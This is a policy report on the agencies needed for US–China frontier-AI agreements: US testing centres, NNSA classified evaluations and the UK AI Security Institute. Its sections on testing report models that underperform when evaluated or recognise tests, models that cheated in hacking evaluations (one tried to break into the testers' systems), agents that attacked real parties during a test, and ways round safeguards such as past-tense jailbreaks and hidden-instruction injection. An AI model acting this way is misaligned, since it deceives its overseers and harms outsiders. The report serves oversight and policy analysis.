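# The national and bilateral institutions needed for agreements on frontier AI

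## What an agreement on frontier AI requires of governments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China build most of the world's notable models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to begin a government dialogue on the technology's risks. Whatever such talks produce, officials in each government will have to carry it out by examining the models, deciding which are dangerous, making companies comply and dealing with their counterparts in the other government.

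### Frontier models and the firms that build them

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a very large amount of text, images or other data through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This process adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, until the network handles new material well. The developer then refines the model for particular uses and builds it into a product. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown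 about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Some writers define frontier AI by how dangerous a model is instead of how capable it is compared with other models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) follows an earlier definition of frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. An agreement that uses this definition needs somebody who can measure danger, whereas a rule for "the most capable models" needs constant updating because the best models of one year are ordinary the next.

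Private companies know the most about frontier AI systems. Bengio and colleagues list what a developer knows and a government usually does not: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of the company's own tests. Companies keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. They also have internal models stronger than any the public can use, and few outsiders could afford to rebuild a model to check a company's account of it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with the same imbalance in court disputes, adds to this list the logs of how a system behaves in use.

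In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it said was too destabilising for cybersecurity to release publicly. Anthropic had found the danger itself, and it also chose the small group of organisations that got access. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency waited weeks for an invitation, and Chinese officials asked for access without success.

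### What governments could agree on

The least demanding kind of agreement is an exchange of information. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and the two compare methods, such as ways of testing whether a model can devise new pathogens or evade its operators. Even this requires people who can tell which details are safe to share, because knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that both sides withhold the prompts they use to draw sensitive data out of models and the specialist biology they feed in.

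Incident notification, in which one government undertakes to warn the other when a model does or nearly does serious harm, requires more. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the main reason for it: a government hit by a malfunctioning AI system may mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for such warnings. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

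Under shared testing standards, both countries would test for the same dangers in comparable ways, so each could interpret the other's results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, lists risk evaluations and risk-management standards among the areas where competitors gain by working together. Singer compares such standards to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI tests are new and mostly unstandardised, and that models change after release as developers update them and users discover new things they can do. The dialogue has not got as far as standards. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and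 competition* (2026).

The most demanding agreements would limit what developers may build or release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft among the strictest of these, would ban training above a set threshold and have governments consolidate AI chips, monitor their production and verify their use. A limit on release is milder because the developer may build the model but has to wait before releasing it.

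### Five functions, and the gap between knowledge and power

All of these need working institutions, some more than others. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, sorts the work into five functions. Technical evaluation means using structured tests to find out what a model can do. National-security review means judging how useful that ability would be to an enemy, which often takes secret knowledge of weapons or of weak points in a country's own networks. The work also requires an understanding of industrial policy, including what a delay would cost the developer and the industries that rely on it. Diplomatic coordination gives the other government one position to negotiate with instead of several. Political authorisation means a decision by someone senior enough that the agencies have to follow it.

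Several agencies could do all five between them if something coordinated their work, but Asia Society finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has that coordination yet. It calls the central weakness the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the bodies able to test frontier models are not the ones with power over them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI) has the government's largest pool of testing expertise, but it works through voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot block a model's release. The security agencies have rank and legal powers but were not designed to test AI models. China's regulators clear AI services before launch, but Beijing has no empowered body that specialises in frontier risk.

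Xiao uses the same phrase for a somewhat different gap, between governments as a whole and the companies and universities that have the newest knowledge. A government can close one gap without closing the other. Hiring fifty researchers from the leading companies would help with Xiao's gap, but it would do little for the Asia Society's if all fifty went to an office that can only give advice.

### One commitment, step by step

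Suppose two governments agree that no developer in either country may release a model above a set level of hacking ability until the developer's own government has tested it. This hypothetical commitment is modest compared with a ban on training.

Someone first has to define the level of hacking ability that the agreement prohibits. Hacking ability has no natural unit, so the two governments might define the limit by a task: a model must not be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in, say, ten out of fifty well-defended programs without human help. Setting this limit requires evaluators who know what a test can measure, cyber agencies that know which abilities would help an attacker, and someone who can estimate how many companies the limit would affect. Counting the computing power used in training would be easier, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now improve models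 by letting them compute for longer while in use, so a model can stay below a training threshold and still be very good at hacking.

The United States has begun to set a capability threshold for its own use. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. Secrecy makes sense domestically because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber operators can do, but it is awkward in an agreement with China, which cannot match a threshold it hasn't seen. If the two governments never settle on a common threshold, each will apply its own, and neither will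 be able to show that the other has broken the agreement.

Whoever runs the test needs the model before its public release, along with time, computers and a secure place to work. Only a test can show whether a model is above the level, so the government must either screen every new model or trust developers to report the ones that come close. Tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, that some have underperformed in evaluations, and that putting a harmful request into the past tense has got round safeguards. Inexperienced testers could miss these problems and pass a dangerous model in good faith, and a government with no capable testers can only relay what the developer tells it. The agreement would also have to specify how much an update may change a model before it needs a new test.

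To stop a release, a government needs the legal power to make the developer hand over the model and wait. The June order rules this out by expressly prohibiting mandatory licensing or preclearance, as K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. Developers decide whether to offer the government up to 30 days of access before release. On those terms, the United States could promise Beijing only that it would ask, and the agreement would bind only the developers that would have cooperated anyway. Acting after release may be too late, because once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, no order can bring the copies back. The hypothetical commitment also requires a test without specifying what happens if a model fails. Deciding whether that model may still be released, to whom and with what safeguards, involves both security and industry, so a testing office could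 hardly do it alone.

Next, someone has to tell the other government about it. A foreign ministry can deliver the message but will struggle to answer follow-up questions. The testers could answer them but may not know what they are allowed to disclose. A useful notice would give the date, method and result of the test, and leave out how the testers got the model to attack anything. Someone in the other government also has to understand the notice, which is why Asia Society stresses counterparts, bodies in the two governments with comparable knowledge and standing. Silence is also risky, because leaders who know nothing of the other side's testing will, Sheehan argues, assume that there is none and that their rival has dropped safety in order to race.

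The hardest job is verification, checking that the other party is doing what it agreed to do. Without it, a government that keeps its promise cannot know whether it is the only one doing so. Released models are fairly easy to check. If a Chinese company releases a model, American testers can try it, and if it scores above the level, Washington can ask to see the record of the earlier test. But a high score shows only that the model is dangerous, not whether anyone tested it before, and this method cannot detect a model that stays inside a company or an army. Going further requires access to the other side's laboratories or files. Chinese researchers already argue that serious safety assessment requires access to the systems in question, and Asia Society warns that in Washington this can sound like an attempt to get American technology. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation,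 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful, arguing that decades of arms control have taught the main states how to monitor an adversary, and that cryptography may let inspectors confirm facts about a model remotely without seeing its secrets.

Different agencies do these jobs, and they will disagree. An intelligence service may want to keep secret a test result that the diplomats have promised to share. Someone with the leader's backing has to settle such disputes, probably within days.

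### Weak bureaucracy or distrust

Many specialists would say that the United States and China fail to agree because they distrust each other and both want to win, and that better institutions would change little. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at a US national laboratory, lists competition first among the obstacles, along with disagreements over values and the role of the United Nations. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anyone who believes that will see each month that a test delays an American model as a month gained by China.

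Suspicion also affects the talks themselves. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish to talk as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. On the Chinese side, Xiao complains of American sanctions and export controls, and calls the main obstacles to joint work against terrorist and criminal misuse "less technical than political". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* offers some historical support, citing political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. The study found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

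Asia Society concedes most of this, calling its causal claim "deliberately bounded". It holds that distrust and competition remain fundamental, and that weak bureaucracy explains only why cooperation may not follow even when leaders want it. It argues that without agencies to do the work, a summit "produces a channel rather than a process".

The one earlier round of official talks, in Geneva in 2024, does not settle the question, partly because the two camps describe it differently. Asia Society blames the use of generalist diplomats and White House staff who had no technical capacity behind them. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. His account fits the distrust explanation better, but a government without its own frontier-AI testers might have sent diplomats anyway.

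Governments choose some of their own weakness, which is a harder problem for the bureaucratic explanation. The White House chose not to give anyone power over releases. It prohibited licensing, and President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In this case, the missing authority is a result of competition. Asia Society partly allows for this when it calls bureaucratic capacity the constraint "through which strategic mistrust becomes operationally binding".

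Whether distrust or lack of capacity matters more probably depends on the agreement. Sheehan argues that two sides can exchange testing methods without trusting each other's intentions. Each learns whether the other understands a danger and has worked on it, and both need competent people to show this and to judge it. Lack of capacity alone could therefore make such an exchange fail. Distrust matters much more for a limit on training or release, because the side that cheats may gain a lead. Capacity still matters there, because a suspicious government will want verification, which requires skilled staff.

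Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Any institution, whether in Washington, Beijing, London or Brussels, should therefore be judged by how fast its government built it and by whether it can test a frontier model, set a threshold, coordinate the other agencies, act on what it finds and deal with a counterpart abroad.

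## The US testing centre and the nuclear laboratories

The US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models has had three names in three years. The department created it as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has worked on measurement for more than 120 years. NIST mostly writes standards that companies adopt because they find them useful, and the new institute took the same approach.

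In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the centre as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Trump's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks, which CAISI summarised as security research, national-security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards. In autumn 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name matches an order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

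The centre is a small office with a long list of current duties, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. It is to be the industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including any hidden backdoors, and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

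That last duty fits poorly with the idea of the centre as a counterpart for Chinese testers. An office that grades Chinese models in public and defends American companies abroad will have trouble presenting itself to Beijing as a neutral technical body. Asia Society similarly calls the centre indispensable to any serious talks on evaluation but politically awkward as a formal diplomatic partner.

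### What the developers agree to

The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that under each memorandum, the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

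In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that no one outside the companies could use, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's emphasis had moved from general safety to national security and competition with other countries, but the main term of the agreements, access to models before release, stayed the same after the president and the centre's name changed.

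Developers often give testers a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it partly measures how well the refusals work. With the safeguards off, testers can find out what the model could do for someone who got round them.

The tests concentrate on a few dangerous skills. In cybersecurity, the centre checks whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and automate the steps of an attack. In biology and chemistry, it tests computational skills such as predicting and designing biological molecules. It also tries to break the models' defences, both by hand and with automated tools.

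The developer gets the findings as feedback. Experts from other government agencies can take part in the tests, and they comment on them through a standing group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The public has no right to see anything. Even the terms of access have become harder to check. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain press reports that the centre had removed documents about the agreements.

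A developer that refuses breaks no law and can release its model on schedule. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions no minimum period of access and no penalty. A company could therefore also agree to testing but hand over its model, say, two days before launch, and the centre could do little more than complain.

The government has some indirect leverage. The centre has an arrangement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to evaluate AI before the government procures it, so a company that wants federal customers has a reason to stay on good terms with the centre. Asia Society notes that the Commerce Department also used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But that authority belongs to a different part of the department, and lawmakers designed it to keep technology away from foreigners, so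 it is a clumsy way to make a developer wait for a test.

### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

The centre doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are free to download. It downloaded the weights to test most of the Chinese models it has written about. Its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, gives a good idea of what the centre's staff can do.

Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on the centre's own rented servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, and first reproduced two of the company's published scores to make sure they had set the model up properly. They then compared it with three American models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent, among others:

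| Model | ExploitBench (hacking) | CTF-Archive (hacking) | PortBench (software) | SWE-Bench Verified (software) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 32 (estimate) | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
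| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

ExploitBench is the closest of these to the kind of test an agreement on hacking ability would need. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still contains it, along with the patch that later fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The model scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing. GLM-5.2 got about a fifth of the available points and Mythos Preview got well over half.

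The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models depends heavily on the benchmark. They are level on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 gets about half of Mythos Preview's score. The centre wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the centre's private test. A government that relied on Z.ai's figures would have overestimated the model's coding ability.

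To put all the results on one scale, the centre borrowed item response theory from school testing, where it estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In the centre's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. The centre fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about ten times in eleven if it scored 400 points higher.

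By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. By a separate calculation for hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Either way, it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out. In April the centre had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These lags give a useful rough picture, but they depend on the choice of benchmarks, and several of the maths tests no longer separate the leading models.

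The tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer ExploitBench tasks, where it had to develop an attack step by step without being told of a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. The centre also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to trick the model into working for an attacker, but none of the publicly available attacks succeeded.

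The comparison of safeguards is less even than the comparison of abilities. The centre tested American models with all the filters their companies add, and Chinese models without any, because that is how someone running the downloaded weights would use them. Testing without filters makes sense for judging danger, since anyone who runs a model on their own computers can strip out its safeguards. But the results would be a poor basis for telling Beijing that Z.ai is careless, because the company's own online service might well have done better.

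American politics does not seem to have determined the results. The centre judged a Chinese company's model to be the best open model in the world and more resistant to hijacking than other open models. The timing of the tests is a bigger limitation. The testers finished on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public, and CAISI (2026) released the findings nine days later. That is quick for a government, but too late for anyone to use the work to stop the release.

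The report also shows what the centre gains from the voluntary agreements. For its tests of ability, the centre had versions of the three American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public. It could not have downloaded these versions. If the companies withdrew from the agreements, the centre would know more about the best Chinese open models than about the best American models.

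### Leadership, money and publication in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed Burns out four days later because of the Anthropic connection. The company was in a dispute with the Department of War at the time. Nearly all the people who know frontier models best have worked for a handful of companies, so very few candidates remain if a past job at one of them can disqualify a director.

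Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and led the centre when it signed the May agreements. He left in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre and still held both jobs in November.

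Between the two departures, White House officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order on testing, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

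Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and asked them to let the centre publish where possible. Khanna made a narrower complaint in August. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and publish its findings as appropriate, but it had reportedly stopped doing so. The GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with that complaint because it does not cover censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* shows that the centre's earlier work on DeepSeek covered it.

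The pause was not total. The GLM-5.2 findings came out in July, five weeks after the reported order, and the centre has since added news items on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It has also asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The centre's news list includes no new assessment of an American model from the same months, and the GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison.

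Those priorities are the reverse of what an agreement with China would need. The Chinese government can already test Chinese models, and it would want to know whether the US government examines American ones closely.

The centre is also short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the Action Plan tasks related to the country's readiness for AI. The two budget figures may count different things, but either is a small fraction of what a developer spends on a single frontier model. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

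In July, NIST unveiled a second route to independent testing, a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which is meant to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers cannot see the data beforehand, the platform could guard against inflated scores like those PortBench exposed. It would not by itself give the government earlier access to models.

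The Associated Press also reported in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a body for coordinating AI policy.

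Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, including those about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions. The opposing view is that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, because test results have no effect if they stay inside NIST, and a small office in a standards agency has few other ways to reach someone who can overrule the Treasury or the NSA.

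The events of the spring and summer make the critics' fear more concrete, though. The White House had already removed one director and reportedly stopped the centre's reports, so it had influence over the centre before this arrangement. An informal line might give the centre some influence over the White House, which it had lacked, but it gives the centre no legal power over a release and can disappear when the official at the other end leaves. A bigger budget, or a published evaluation that an American developer disliked, would be better evidence that the centre had gained from the arrangement.

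### Nuclear tests in classified settings

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has had a steadier record than the Commerce centre, with a much narrower job. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society describes the NNSA and the laboratories as the only parts of the US government that have run classified evaluations of frontier models as an ongoing practice. The Commerce centre's agreements with developers allow classified testing, but under its current duties it leads only on unclassified work.

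The test requires secrecy because a tester has to ask the model about the difficult steps in building a bomb and recognise a correct answer, and both can give away secrets. American law treats information on nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Anthropic's engineers therefore could not run this test properly on their own, so the company supplies the model, and the government supplies the questions and the people who can judge the answers.

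The partners then used some of this knowledge to build a safeguard, a classifier. This is an AI system that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it at a level of secrecy that let the company's technical staff use it. Anthropic built the classifier around that list. In preliminary tests on artificial conversations, the classifier was right about 96% of the time. It missed some weapons questions but flagged no innocent ones.

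An absence of false alarms is valuable, since nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about uranium is a student or merely curious. But artificial conversations are easier to classify than real ones, and someone trying to build a weapon will disguise the question or spread it over many conversations. The classifier also works only where the developer can monitor the traffic, so it offers no protection once a model's weights are public. The Commerce centre pointed out the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

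Anthropic and the NNSA are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another company could copy the classifier fairly easily, but the partnership is harder to repeat in another field. The government must know something important that the company does not, and that knowledge must be compact enough to turn into a list.

Biology lacks both features. Much of what a person would need to make a dangerous pathogen is in published papers, and the expertise is spread over universities, hospitals and drug companies in many countries. Vaccine research and weapons development use the same laboratory methods, so a list of warning signs would flag many scientists doing legitimate work. A small testing office may not even have the means to judge a model's answers. The Commerce centre's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how willingly and fully the model answered,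 but not whether the answers were correct.

Cybersecurity falls somewhere in between. The NSA certainly knows of methods and flaws that companies do not. But private researchers find new flaws all the time, as the best AI models now do, and a defender who wants to fix a flaw often starts by showing how to exploit it. Because so many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, the centre had to give each of its hacking requests for GLM-5.2 a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of those requests but readily helped with the same kind of work when the user did not mention an attack. A classifier would also have difficulty telling malicious requests from legitimate ones.

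The nuclear partnership is also voluntary, so it does nothing to close the gap in authority. But Anthropic has a strong reason to cooperate, because it cannot get the answer anywhere else.

Asia Society suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest starting point for American and Chinese experts, because neither government wants these weapons capabilities to spread to third parties. For nuclear risks, at least, China's weapons laboratories presumably hold the same kind of knowledge as the American ones. Each government could build a classifier from its own secrets, and the two could compare how often their classifiers missed a weapons question without sharing the list of signs used to detect one.

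## The UK AI Security Institute and joint testing with the United States

The US centre has a much better-funded British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In June of that year, only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, according to the taskforce's first progress report (2023). This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join.

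### From one researcher to a testing institute

The taskforce started with £100 million. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the AI taskforce, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

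Eleven weeks after starting work, Hogarth had a team with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, including people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety non-profits. His second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years that autumn, though combined experience is a crude measure of a team. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute around the time of its AI summit in November 2023. By early February 2024, less than eight months after Hogarth's arrival, the institute had begun testing models before their release.

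The taskforce had to follow the ordinary rules of government. The Treasury controlled its spending as it did any department's, and recruits were subject to the usual policies on conflicts of interest and later employment. Its speed probably owed more to political backing. Hogarth could go straight to the prime minister, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had come from running the prime minister's domestic private office.

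Those conflict-of-interest rules let Britain hire from the companies it was going to test. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and became the institute's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher, joined as research director in February 2024. When AISI announced his appointment, it recounted that a potential recruit had told Hogarth in July 2023 that the government might never get someone like Irving. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at the US centre because of a similar background.

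Recruitment was the hardest part of building the taskforce. Pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned", and leading companies also offered prestige, according to the second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. A government department could hardly compete on salary, so the institute offered researchers plenty of computing power, early access to the best models and good colleagues. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The team first relied on the data science unit at 10 Downing Street for computing, then helped the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a national computing facility for AI research.

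By September 2023, before the taskforce had much of a team, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had all committed to giving it "deep model access", and the prime minister had announced this publicly. No law required them to give access. The taskforce argued that somebody neutral had to run the tests, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own models. A company also benefits from a government test if customers and politicians trust it more than the company's own. The taskforce could also offer expertise that developers lacked, since the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. Finally, few companies would have wanted to refuse a prime minister who was about to host a world summit on AI safety.

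In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and gave it a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. The budget comparison that ABC News published in November 2026 implies it now has about $80 million a year. The US centre has done 40-odd evaluations with far less money, but that number isn't comparable with the UK's count of systems, because one system can be evaluated several times.

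### How the institute runs a hacking test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into and take over without human help.

The institute first builds a target for models to attack. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Once several models could do so, the range no longer distinguished the best from the others. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. One of these, Zero Energy, has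 stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in, so a model has to find a route that they may not know about.

The institute tested versions of OpenAI's models with their hacking safeguards switched off. It ran each model many times, because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol served as the control and failed every time, which suggests that the test was not simply easy.

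Testers also have to decide how much computing a model may use on each attempt. In other work published in 2026, the institute found that raising this limit changed which tasks models could solve. So a finding that a model cannot do a task means only that it could not do the task within the limit tested.

Evaluators also have to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In one case, staff had mistakenly made a test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The institute uses a monitoring program to look for such behaviour, but treats the number of detected cases as a minimum.

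*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results came out. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. The British government used the finding to warn possible victims, which required no power over OpenAI.

Tests like these can themselves cause harm. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, with help from the NCSC, the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design, and that it could resume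 most of the work by 1 October. A government setting up a testing body in a hurry would need security engineers as well as AI researchers from the start.

### When a model suspects a test

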